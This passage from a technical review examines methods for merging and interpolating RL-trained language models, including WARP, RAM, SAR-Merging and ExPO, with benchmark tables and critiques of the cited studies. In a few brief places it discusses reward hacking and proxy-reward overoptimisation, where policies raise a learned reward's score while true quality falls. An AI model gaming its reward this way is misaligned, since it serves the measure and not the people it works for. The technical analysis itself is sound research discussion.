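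| Linear averaging | 22% | 17% | 56% |
| Task arithmetic | 18% | 8.3% | 29% |
| TIES | 19% | 7.1% | 24% |
| DARE with TIES | 19% | 7.1% | 24% |

The RL-trained models lost less than the supervised ones under every method, but with linear averaging the difference looks slight. Most of the RL-trained models' 17% loss from averaging comes from the puzzles, where their score fell from 85.2 to 37.8. On the other four tasks together, averaging lowered the RL-trained models' scores by about 5% and the supervised models' by about 13%. The table also probably understates the supervised losses. Ren and colleagues report a mean score of 61.5 for the unmerged supervised models, but the five task scores average 65.1, which would put the losses from averaging and TIES at 26% and 23%.

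The advantage held for two other RL algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++, and for starting models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. When merged with TIES, supervised models lost 18% to 36% of their instruction-following score, depending on the starting model, while GRPO-trained models lost at most 5%.

One of the three reasons Ren and colleagues offer is that a model learning from its own answers needs smaller corrections. The table of lengths supports this, since supervised training on the model's own answers moved the weights about a third as far as training on a fixed dataset.

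Another is that the updates shrink as the model gets better at the task. RL multiplies each update by the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Supervised training has no such factor. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model is right with probability p, the average size of the advantage is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and 0.095 when it is right 95% of the time. GRPO divides the advantage by its standard deviation, which slows the decline, so the average falls from 1 to 0.44 over the same range.

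The last reason is that RL also trains models on their wrong answers. Without those answers in the updates, the models scored lower on their own tasks and lost more performance when merged.

The team also tested whether any change to the weights would do the same damage. Random changes of the same length as the merge barely hurt either supervised or RL-trained models. Moving the weights towards those of a model trained on another task hurt supervised models, but RL-trained models withstood it. The damage to supervised models therefore came from the direction of the change.

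### Evidence that they merge badly

Wu and colleagues also asked whether sparse changes would make merging easier, and they reached the opposite conclusion. They took public models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and merged them in pairs. The 7B models all came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the accuracy of one RL-trained 7B pair and the only supervised 7B pair on two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

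| | RL pair, GSM8K | RL pair, MATH | Supervised pair, GSM8K | Supervised pair, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.97 | 71.48 | 85.97 | 71.48 |
| Source models | 87.33, 90.82 | 72.54, 80.06 | 86.80, 86.17 | 71.52, 45.54 |
| Linear averaging | 82.41 | 63.02 | 94.16 | 71.92 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.69 | 54.28 | 92.03 | 71.26 |
| TIES | 74.90 | 55.04 | 90.90 | 71.14 |
| DARE | 83.16 | 63.42 | 95.45 | 72.34 |

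The other two RL-trained pairs did no better. Every standard merge of RL-trained 7B models scored below the mean of its source models on both tests, and below the starting model, which is a clear failure of linear mode connectivity.

The pattern is less clear for the 1.5B models. All the standard methods again lowered the RL-trained pairs' MATH scores, but they lowered the supervised pair's too, and task arithmetic raised GSM8K scores for two of the three RL-trained pairs. The two scores for linear averaging, 55.64 and 47.34, are the same for two different pairs of models, which looks like a copying error.

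Wu and colleagues call the problem a "sparsity curse". In their account, each RL run finds its own shortcut through the weights, and these shortcuts are nearly at right angles to each other and don't survive averaging. To illustrate this, they recorded the activity inside one layer while models worked through GSM8K problems and reduced it to two dimensions. The merged supervised model stayed in a region that its family of models often occupied, while the merged RL model landed in an unstable zone between such regions. The plot shows only one merge of each kind and captures about two thirds of the variation.

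### Repairs designed for RL

Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to dilution. When only one of three agents has changed a weight, averaging keeps a third of the change. To test whether such changes matter, they took the starting model and added only the changes unique to one agent. Performance in that agent's field improved markedly, with almost no harm elsewhere. When they divided the same changes by three, much of the benefit disappeared.

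Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), counts how many agents changed each weight by more than 0.00001. If none did, RAM leaves the weight alone. If one did, it keeps that change in full, and if several did, it averages their changes. A variant, RAM+, also enlarges the unique changes to make up for what an agent loses where its changes overlap with others'. It multiplies them by

1 + 0.1 · min(ρ, 2)

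where ρ is the number of the agent's changes that overlap with another agent's, divided by the number that don't. The coding agent shared nearly all its changes, so its unique ones get the maximum factor of 1.2. The memory agent's get about 1.11.

The team merged three public agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures below are means of four test scores in each field.

| | Coding | Tool use | Memory |
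|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist agent | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

The pattern fits the dilution account well. Task arithmetic did not lower scores in coding, where only 6% of the specialist's changes were unique, but it lowered them by 12 points in tool use, where 41% were unique, and by 8 points in memory, where 48% were. The evidence that RAM+ outperforms the specialists is weaker. Its largest gain, from 58.33 to 70.83 on one tool-use test, amounts to three more correct answers if the test has 24 questions, as the spacing of the scores suggests.

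On the 7B pair of maths models in the table above, Wu and colleagues found that RAM scored 73.01 and 53.48, lower than any of the older methods. Dilution was probably not the main cause, because it only pulls a model back towards its starting point, and these merges scored below it.

Wu and colleagues' own fix, SAR-Merging, focuses on weights that two models moved in opposite directions. For each of these weights, it estimates how much each model depends on its own value by averaging the squared gradient of the answer's log-probability over a small set of validation problems. It keeps the change from the model that depends more on its value and discards the other. Where the two models moved a weight in the same direction, it adds their changes. For changes that only one model made, it drops a random 20% of the smaller half and enlarges the rest of that half by a quarter, as DARE would. Finally,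 it multiplies the combined task vector by a chosen factor and adds it to the starting model.

On the same 7B pair, this raised the scores to 86.59 and 70.78. Without the sensitivity step, they fell to 82.94 and 63.52, a bigger drop than from leaving out either the random dropping or the enlarging. SAR-Merging also kept more coding skill than linear averaging when the team merged a 1.5B maths model with a coding model. The coding model alone solved 36.58% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. The merged model solved 15.24% with linear averaging and 30.94% with SAR-Merging.

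The repair improves on the other merges but does not yet justify merging such models. All three repaired 7B merges scored below the starting model on MATH, and a developer could instead have used the better source model, which scored 80.06 in the pair above.

### Why the results disagree

No experiment has settled why Ren and colleagues' models merged well and Wu and colleagues' didn't. The right angles can't be the whole reason, because they also appear where merging works. In *WARP*, merging runs at about 90° to each other raised the reward. McClendon's merged agents completed 14.3% of the AppWorld tasks with TIES and 15.5% with RAM+, compared with 16.1% for a model trained jointly on both sets of tasks and 13.7% for the better specialist. With 168 tasks and one run per model, those differences are too small to distinguish from noise. On a score that gives partial credit, though, the merged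 agents did clearly worse than the jointly trained one, at about 0.45 against 0.54.

One difference is that Ren and colleagues merged models for different tasks, while most of Wu and colleagues' pairs did the same task. The evidence is mostly against the conjecture that models interfere more when they solve the same problems in different ways. The runs in *WARP* shared a reward and merged well. Wu and colleagues' maths and coding models merged badly despite doing different tasks, although they moved only 1.92% of the weights in opposite directions.

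Whether one team trained all the models may matter more. Ren and colleagues, Ramé and colleagues, and McClendon each trained all the models they merged. The public 7B models were trained with three different RL algorithms and may also have needed different prompts or answer formats. Cohere found that small differences in formatting could damage a merge. A merged model that mixes up two formats could lose marks for correct answers, which would help explain scores below the starting model's. This explanation seems the most plausible, but it too is a conjecture, and Yuan and colleagues merged public agents from separate projects without any such collapse. A direct test would compare merges of same-task models trained with one recipe to merges of same-task models trained with several.

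In the 7B comparison, a weak supervised model made merging look more beneficial on MATH than it was. That model scored 45.54, far below the starting model's 71.48, which lowered the mean against which Wu and colleagues measured the merge. Linear averaging beat that mean by 13.39 points but beat the better source model by only 0.40. The supervised merge did make a real gain on GSM8K, from 86.80 to 94.16. These results do not explain why scores fell for the RL-trained pairs.

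The merging method affects how much performance is lost. In *No Task Vector Is an Island*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) merged published RL specialists in several ways and averaged the scores across tasks.

| | SmolLM3-3B, three tasks | Qwen3-4B, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 31.90 | 57.23 |
| Plain sum of task vectors | 32.45 | 54.81 |
| TIES | 32.16 | 55.38 |
| Task arithmetic (scaled sum) | 26.89 | 50.82 |

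Scaling the sum lowered performance by about 5.6 points on one model and 4.0 on the other. Dilution would explain this drop if the scaling factor was below one, as it usually is in task arithmetic. But full-strength changes aren't always best. On science questions, the Qwen specialist scored 44.95, the scaled sum 42.93 and the plain sum 35.86. The choice of merging method also can't explain why the two main studies differ, since TIES, DARE and task arithmetic all failed when Wu and colleagues tried them on the 7B RL-trained pairs.

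### What may differ with learned reward models

Apart from *WARP*, the RL evidence in these comparisons comes mostly from verifiable rewards. Applying it to RLHF takes some inference.

The argument about fading updates is the least certain to apply to RLHF. A maths model that answers correctly nearly every time has little left to learn from a right-or-wrong reward. A reward model gives graded scores, so one acceptable answer can still score higher than another, and training can keep changing the model to raise its score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward kept rising long after the gold score had peaked. A KL penalty would eventually offset this pressure, but developers often stop training before that point. RLHF may therefore produce longer task vectors that are harder to merge, though none of these experiments compares the two kinds of reward directly.

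DPO also usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it may not get the benefit of training on a model's own answers. Its task vectors could be more like those of supervised training, which is a reason for caution about the DPO results on merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

The angle between two task vectors also doesn't reliably show whether the models behave alike. The runs in *WARP* used the same reward model and all raised its score, yet their task vectors were nearly orthogonal. A developer who looked only at the angle could therefore miss that two policies had learned the same bad habit.

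## Merging repeated runs on one reward, and interpolating towards the starting model

*WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies), by Ramé and colleagues, eases the trade-off between raising the reward and keeping KL low. Its runs all shared one reward model, so they had no conflicting preferences to balance. The method averages weights within each run, then across runs, and finally between the merged model and the starting model. The procedure can then begin again from the result.

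### A moving average as the KL anchor

Each run uses REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than PPO, which adjusts the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. An answer y to a prompt x earns

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_anchor(y|x) )

In ordinary RLHF the anchor is the starting model, which never changes. WARP's anchor is a running average of the policy's own weights. After each training step it becomes

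θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ_policy

With μ = 0.01, the starting model's share of the anchor shrinks by 1% per step, to 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. From then on, the anchor is a slightly out-of-date copy of the policy, about 99 steps behind if the policy moves at a steady speed in one direction. The penalty therefore soon stops limiting how far the policy moves from the starting model, though it still limits how fast the policy changes.

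The team trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, for up to 9,000 steps. With a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62. Lowering β to 0.01 raised that level to about −0.46. With no penalty, the reward rose very fast, but KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and the team stopped the run. The moving anchor with β = 0.1 reached a higher reward than either fixed-anchor run, and at low KL it matched the better of the two. Halving μ or doubling β improved the trade-off slightly but slowed training.

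Part of the benefit may come from the quality of the anchor. In the runs with a fixed anchor, the team also kept a moving average of the policy's weights, which matched or beat the policy in the trade-off between reward and KL. A policy tied to such an average learns partly by imitating a slightly better model.

### Spherical interpolation between runs

WARP then merges M policies from separate runs, each with its own moving anchor. For two task vectors τ₁ and τ₂ with an angle Ω between them, spherical interpolation gives

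θ_merged = θ₀ + [ sin((1−λ)Ω) / sin Ω ] · τ₁ + [ sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ] · τ₂

With equal shares (λ = ½) and an angle of 90°, each coefficient is sin 45° / sin 90°, or 0.71. The table compares this with linear averaging for two task vectors of equal length.

| | Linear averaging | Spherical interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of each task vector | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Length of the merged task vector | 71% of the original | 100% of the original |
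| A change that both runs made equally | kept in full | enlarged by 41% |
| A change that only one run made | halved | cut to 71% |

When two models are merged equally, spherical interpolation changes the weights in the same direction as linear averaging, but by more. It multiplies the averaged task vector by 1/cos(Ω/2), where Ω is the angle between the two task vectors. This factor is 1.41 at 90° and 1.15 at 60°. If both runs changed a weight by the same amount, that weight ends up further from its starting value in the merged model than in either run, whether the change was an improvement or an error.

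In the Gemma experiments, spherical interpolation raised the reward above that of both source models, with the peak at equal shares, and slightly raised KL. Linear averaging raised the reward less but clearly lowered KL. Ramé and colleagues explain the lower KL with a short proof. If the merged policy's probabilities are close to the mean of the two source policies' probabilities, which is reasonable when the weights have changed little, then

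KL(merged) ≤ (1−λ) · KL(policy 1) + λ · KL(policy 2)

because KL is a convex function. Two runs at a KL of 80 and 100 would give an equal average at 90 or below.

The two methods suit different purposes, but it is less clear that one is better. When the team scaled both merged task vectors by factors from 0 to 2, the methods performed about equally at low KL, and spherical interpolation did better at high KL. In an equal merge of two models, scaling would make the methods identical if the angle between the task vectors were the same in every layer. WARP applies the spherical formula separately to each of Gemma's 28 layers, so the only real difference is that it stretches some layers slightly more than others. Either this difference or chance could explain the better results at high KL.

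Spherical interpolation has to be applied to the task vectors. Training changes the weights so little that the full weights of two fine-tuned models are almost parallel, and as the angle between them nears zero, the coefficients approach 0.5. When the team tried spherical interpolation on the full weights, it behaved much like linear averaging.

The formula covers only two models, so for more the team merges the first two, then merges the result with the third at λ = ⅓, and so on. If the task vectors are all at right angles, this gives later models less weight. Three models get coefficients of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, and five get 0.54, 0.54, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31. Ramé and colleagues concede that this procedure is not the best possible, though the results varied little across five experiments. Merging more runs, up to five, kept improving the trade-off. With linear averaging, adding runs mainly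 lowered KL, which is expected because the mean of five orthogonal task vectors has only 45% of their length.

### Interpolating back towards the start

The merged model has a high reward and a high KL. WARP's next step draws it back towards the model from which the runs began:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

Interpolating towards the starting model multiplies the merged task vector by η. The team usually used η = 0.3, which discards 70% of the change. Varying η from 0 to 1 gives a range of models without more training.

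Ramé and colleagues use a lemma to explain why this gives a good trade-off between reward and KL. Under the lemma, the interpolated models keep at least a proportional share of the merged model's reward gain, with no more than a proportional share of its KL. For example, if merging raised the reward by 1 point at a KL of 100, then η = 0.3 would keep at least 0.3 points at a KL of 30 or less. The KL bound follows from convexity, as before, but the reward bound is an assumption, a form of linear mode connectivity that the team based on its own measurements.

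In those measurements, the shape of the reward curve mattered more than the shape of the KL curve. KL was almost a straight line in η, so cutting the change from the starting model by 70% cut KL by only slightly more than 70%. For very small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance, and the same step would have cut it by 91%, so these policies had evidently moved well beyond that range. Reward rose steeply at first and then flattened, so removing much of the merged model's change reduced its reward by a smaller proportion.

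The lemma compares the interpolated models with a straight line between the starting and merged models on a plot of reward against KL. But a developer could instead stop training earlier, and the path of an ordinary run may also lie above that line. Only experiments can show whether interpolating is better than stopping early, and WARP did better in them. When two or more runs were merged, the interpolated models had higher reward at the same KL than the source runs had during training. Training for longer and then interpolating back gave more reward even at low KL. Interpolation helped much less with only one run.

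Moving back towards the starting model should also restore some variety. As KL rose, two answers to the same prompt became more similar in meaning, as measured by the learned metric BLEURT.

### Repeating the procedure on Gemma 7B

WARP can start another round of training from the interpolated model, so η acts like a step size. Starting the second iteration from η = 0.5 instead of 0.3 gave better results at high KL and worse results below a KL of about 65. Merging the runs from both starting points gave even better results but required twice as much training.

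The full experiment had five iterations with two runs in each. Every iteration improved the trade-off between reward and KL, but the later ones improved it less. The rewards were measured with the same reward model that trained the policies, because Ramé and colleagues had used the largest one available and had no stronger model to serve as a control. They acknowledge that their reward model tracks human preferences well only at low KL.

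They therefore also compared answers side by side with those of Mistral and Mixtral, open models from Mistral AI. "Much better" counts as 1.5, "better" as 1, "slightly better" as 0.5 and a tie as 0, with negative scores for losses. The paper doesn't name the judge, though it cites work on using language models as judges.

| | Against Mistral 7B v0.2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, an earlier release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
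| One run with the moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A score of 0.18 is a modest lead, equivalent to being slightly better on 36% of prompts and tying on the rest. Most of the improvement came in the first two iterations, and none came after the third, although the proxy reward was still rising. Answers also got longer as KL rose, which may have influenced the judge.

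This is the best evidence in *WARP* that merging improves answers and not only the proxy reward. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the model from the third iteration took six training runs and the baseline took one. A fair test would compare that model with a single run given the same total training, or with the best of six runs.

The benchmark results leave more room for doubt.

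| | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP, programming | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 53.1 | 58.8 |

WARP scored higher than Gemma 1.1 on all six tests, which suggests that it did not cause much forgetting. But Gemma 1.1 is a separate release with its own training, so WARP's 11-point lead on GSM8K could come as much from different data or a different reward model as from merging. The single run with the moving anchor would have been a better baseline, but the team published no benchmark scores for it.

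### Averaging the checkpoints of one run

Merging several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in one run, takes less compute than merging repeated runs. Ramé and colleagues averaged the checkpoints from steps 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000, then interpolated towards the starting model. The average did no better than the last checkpoint alone. They conclude that checkpoints from one run are too similar for merging to help.

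The angles support this explanation. McClendon's cosine of about 0.8 between two checkpoints of one run corresponds to an angle of about 37°. Averaging two such vectors keeps 95% of their length and changes their direction by less than 20°. The checkpoints differ too little for averaging to remove much.

Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, report small gains from merging checkpoints with unequal shares. They rank the checkpoints by training loss, starting from 0 for the lowest, and give a checkpoint with rank k and loss ℓ a share proportional to

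p^(q^k) / ℓ

where p is below 1 and q is above 1. Dividing by the loss alone would hardly change the shares, because losses differ so little late in training, and the extra factor exaggerates the ranking. With p = 0.7, q = 1.5 and three nearly equal losses, the shares are 40%, 34% and 26%. A variant ranks checkpoints by age and favours the latest.

In one of their experiments, they trained Gemma-2B on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, using low-rank adapters and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The best merge combined five checkpoints spaced 3,000 steps apart and improved the average score on a toxicity test and a truthfulness test by 0.99% over the final checkpoint. On mathematics, after supervised training, the best merge gained 1.76%.

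Yu and Choi tried many merges and picked the best one using the same tests they report, so some of this gain is probably luck. WARP also measured something different, reward at a given KL, and its policy learned from its own answers. A 1% improvement on two benchmarks could occur without any improvement in the trade-off between reward and KL.

### Recovering lost abilities in a single aligned model

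Interpolating towards the starting model also reduces the alignment tax, the loss of earlier abilities during RLHF. Lin and colleagues studied this with a single aligned model, without merging separate runs. Their main experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the policy generates 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the best one, and the policy trains on the selected answers before generating new ones.

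The team compared interpolation with other remedies for forgetting, including early stopping, low-rank adapters, and penalties on changes to the weights or the model's outputs. These all reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward, and hardly any matched interpolation. With PPO, interpolation also clearly beat KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

The strongest alternative to interpolation was replay, which mixes pre-training text into the RLHF data so that the model keeps training on it. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay beat interpolation only on reading comprehension and did worse on common-sense questions and translation. OpenLLaMA's pre-training text contains 1.2 trillion tokens, and any practical sample will miss much of what the model learned from it. Interpolation needs no sample, since the starting model's weights already contain those abilities.

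#### Why some layers benefit more

Lin and colleagues offer a theory based on a simple classifier. Suppose each of two models relies on n weak clues, any of which may mislead it with probability p, and n_s of the clues are common to both. The accuracy of one model is F((1−p)√n), where F is an increasing function. The accuracy of the averaged model is

F( √2 · (1−p) · n / √(n + n_s) )

If the models share every clue, the two expressions are equal and averaging gains nothing. If they share none, the averaged model does as well as a single model with twice as many clues. This holds only when both models' clues are relevant to the same task, because a second model's clues don't help if they are for an unrelated task.

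A starting model and its RLHF version are good at different things, so the theory predicts gains only where those skills rely on shared features. Lin and colleagues argue that they do so in the layers nearest the input, which represent words and simple patterns. They divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and interpolated one block at a time. Interpolating only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and the same happened with PPO and DPO. These results match the theory's prediction, even though the theory describes a classifier with independent clues, which is very different from a language model.

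Their refinement, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each block its own ratio while holding the mean ratio fixed. Because searching for the ratios with RL would be awkward, the team collects about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model and picks the ratios that make the merged model most likely to write them. Three blocks worked better than six or nine, which gave higher reward but worse reading comprehension. This suggests that with more ratios, the search had begun to overfit the reward.

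The team applied this to two public models already trained with DPO. The win rate is measured against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality with GPT-4 as the judge.

| | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
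| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, mostly by a little. RLHF seems to have modestly reduced these models' abilities, and averaging restored some of them without an obvious loss in chat quality.

Lin and colleagues recommend a mean ratio of 0.2 for general use. Their formula multiplies the RLHF model by this ratio, so 0.2 would keep only a fifth of what RLHF changed. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that alignment did not suffer, so 0.2 may be the starting model's share instead. It would be safer to test both readings before adopting the figure.

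### Extrapolating past the trained model

The line between the starting model and the trained one continues beyond the trained model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, propose a method called ExPO that follows it:

θ_new = θ₁ + α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting model, θ₁ is the model after DPO or RLHF, and α is a positive number. This is the same as interpolation towards the start with η = 1 + α, so α = 0.3 means η = 1.3. It needs no training.

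The argument for stepping beyond the trained model is that training improves alignment along the direction θ₁ − θ₀, so if alignment is still improving when training stops, a further step in that direction should improve it more. For a small step of size α, the expected gain is α times the slope of the alignment score in that direction. Zheng and colleagues think the slope is usually still positive because a KL penalty holds training back and because a reward model captures only part of what people prefer. If training has already gone past the peak, the same step makes alignment worse.

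They tested twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, five trained with RLHF and the others with DPO or a repeated form of it. For each model they chose α between 0.1 and 0.5, using a reward model that was not used to train that model. AlpacaEval 2.0 also includes a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The table shows five of the twelve models.

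| | Win rate | After ExPO | Length-controlled | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β (DPO) | 10.2% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Starling-7B-β (RLHF) | 26.6% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| InternLM2-7B (RLHF) | 20.5% | 28.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| InternLM2-20B (RLHF) | 36.1% | 46.2% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| Tulu-2-70B (DPO) | 15.4% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 25.7% |

All twelve models improved on both measures. The average gain was 4.4 points before the length correction and 2.1 after it, so about half of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. The remaining gain is still worthwhile, since the method takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

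Extrapolation helped models with little training the most. Zheng and colleagues ran DPO on different fractions of one preference dataset and extrapolated from each result. They measured length-controlled win rates, and the starting model's was 8.7%.

| Share of the data used | After DPO | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
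| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The extrapolated model trained on a fifth of the data beat the one trained on all of it. This fits the idea that a short run moves the model in a good direction but stops early. The results for larger shares are harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the 40% model had learned to rely on length, but that does not explain why the model trained on all the data gained more than the 40% model. Each share had only one run, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

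The method also requires θ₁ to have been trained from θ₀. Extrapolating between two separately trained RLHF models did not help, since the direction from one to the other does not necessarily lead to better answers. Extrapolating from a pre-trained model through its supervised version made the answers worse, and extrapolating between two models from different pre-training runs produced a model that collapsed.

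ExPO and layer-wise averaging move in opposite directions, but both raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, ExPO from 10.2% to 11.1% and averaging from 8.10% to 9.32%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 10% has a sampling error of about one point, and neither gain is large enough to show which direction is right for this model. The methods need not conflict, because the best point on the line through the starting and trained models may lie before the trained model or beyond it, depending on the measure. Translation skill would tend to peak nearer the starting model, and the proxy reward further from it. A developer who can evaluate models easily can try both directions and choose, but risks selecting a model that does well only on the score used to choose it.

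### Averages as reference models, and later use

Developers can train against an averaged model instead of releasing it, as WARP does with its moving anchor. Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, average two supervised models from separate fine-tuning runs and use the result as the reference in PPO's KL penalty. Unlike WARP's anchor, this reference stays fixed during training. They argue that the average sits in a better region of the weights than either model, so the policy can safely move further from it. They report better results than ordinary PPO with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B.

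Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, apply merging to DPO run in several rounds. In each round, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model sorts them into better and worse, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The latest policy usually becomes the reference model for the next round, so the reference includes any mistakes that policy has picked up. Fu and Xue instead use a weighted average of the policies from all the rounds so far as the reference.

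To learn the coefficients, training freezes the old policies and adjusts only their shares of the average, so that the average gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. It also adds a bonus for even shares, because without one the shares collapsed onto a single policy and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with 10% of the preference labels deliberately reversed. GPT-4.1-nano compared the answers with those of the starting model. All three methods begin with the same first round, which gave a win rate of 56.8%.

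| Reference model for the next round | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| Plain average of past policies | 62.4% | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Learned average of past policies | 62.9% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

Ordinary repeated DPO got worse in the third round, but both the plain and the learned average prevented the decline. On unfamiliar prompts, the plain average did nearly as well as the learned one, so most of the protection on those prompts came from averaging itself.

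Fu and Xue describe the method as a defence against noisy labels accumulating over the rounds, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With no reversed labels, the learned average still scored higher in the third round, 70.8% to 63.9%. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, both methods scored about 50%.

The decline in round 3 does not look like ordinary reward hacking either. In reward hacking, the score from the reward model used in training would normally keep rising while quality fell. Here, the same reward model sorted the answers and scored the finished policies, and the average score fell from 0.621 to 0.589 when the latest policy was the reference. The paper calls this reward model the "gold" reward, but it cannot serve as a control reward because it supplied the training labels.

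Google has continued to merge models in its later Gemma releases. According to the Gemma 2 report (2024), which cites *WARP*, the team averaged models from runs with different settings. The Gemma 3 report (2025) says its RL stage builds on improved versions of three methods: WARP, the averaged reward models in *WARM*, and BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. Neither report compares a merged model with an unmerged one, so they are evidence that Google found merging worth using, but they don't show how much it contributed.

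## What the training runs cost, and the cheaper alternatives

A developer who merges RL-trained models pays to train the source models, merge them and choose the coefficients. Training is by far the largest expense, and the merge itself costs almost nothing. Averaging three models of 7 billion parameters takes about 35 billion additions and multiplications, roughly as many as generating two or three tokens (words or pieces of words) with one such model. In practice a merge takes minutes, mainly because the files are large.

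The cost of choosing coefficients falls in between, because each candidate merge has to answer test prompts and have its answers scored. Three rewards, with coefficients in steps of 0.1, give 66 candidates. At 500 prompts each, the search takes 33,000 answers, about 3% as many as one of WARP's 9,000-step runs generates. Four rewards give 286 candidates and 143,000 answers, or about 12%. Human judges and long agentic tests cost much more per answer. At Cohere, the bottleneck was evaluation rather than merging.

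### One step of RLHF

In each training step, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the anchor for the KL penalty computes how likely it would have been to generate them. An optimiser then updates the policy's weights.

By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read or write a token, and about 6N to train on one. If all the models are the same size, the update therefore accounts for half of the arithmetic. But writing the answers usually takes most of the time. A model can read a finished answer all at once, but it has to write one token at a time and fetch its weights from memory for each. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that generation took up most of the time in its training steps, so low-rank adapters saved memory but little time. DPO takes less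 GPU time largely because it skips generation.

REINFORCE needs three models in memory: the policy, the anchor and the reward model. PPO normally adds a value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will earn. PPO uses these predictions to calculate whether each part of the answer turned out better or worse than predicted. The value model is trained alongside the policy, so in a standard setup it needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold its weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The anchor and the reward model, which run without being trained, need about 2 bytes per parameter.

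| Model, at 7 billion parameters | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, in training | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Anchor | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Value model, in training | – | 112 GB |
| Total | 140 GB | 252 GB |

These totals leave out the memory needed to process the text. Each extra reward model in an ensemble would add 14 GB. GRPO needs no value model, but it has to generate several answers to each prompt.

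### What RL runs cost in 2025 and 2026

Published figures for a single RL run range from about 100 to 100,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports using about 61,000 GPU-hours for its entire study. Its largest group of experiments used about 32,000 GPU-hours for 324 runs, an average of about 99 per run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is equivalent to running 1,000 GPUs for just over four days.

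*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports what it took to train five specialists from one 4-billion-parameter model. Each trained for 400 steps, generating 819,200 answers.

| Specialist | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Coding | 6,404 |
| Mathematics | 4,782 |
| Tool use | 2,271 |
| Instruction following | 1,180 |
| Science | 1,141 |

The coding run cost 5.6 times as much as the science run, because answers differ in length and some rewards take longer to compute. Step counts are therefore a fair way to compare costs only within the same task. These figures are also hard to apply to RLHF, because the five specialists learned from automatic checks and wrote long chains of reasoning. Ordinary chat answers are shorter and probably cheaper to generate, though a reward model has to score each one.

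### WARP's bill

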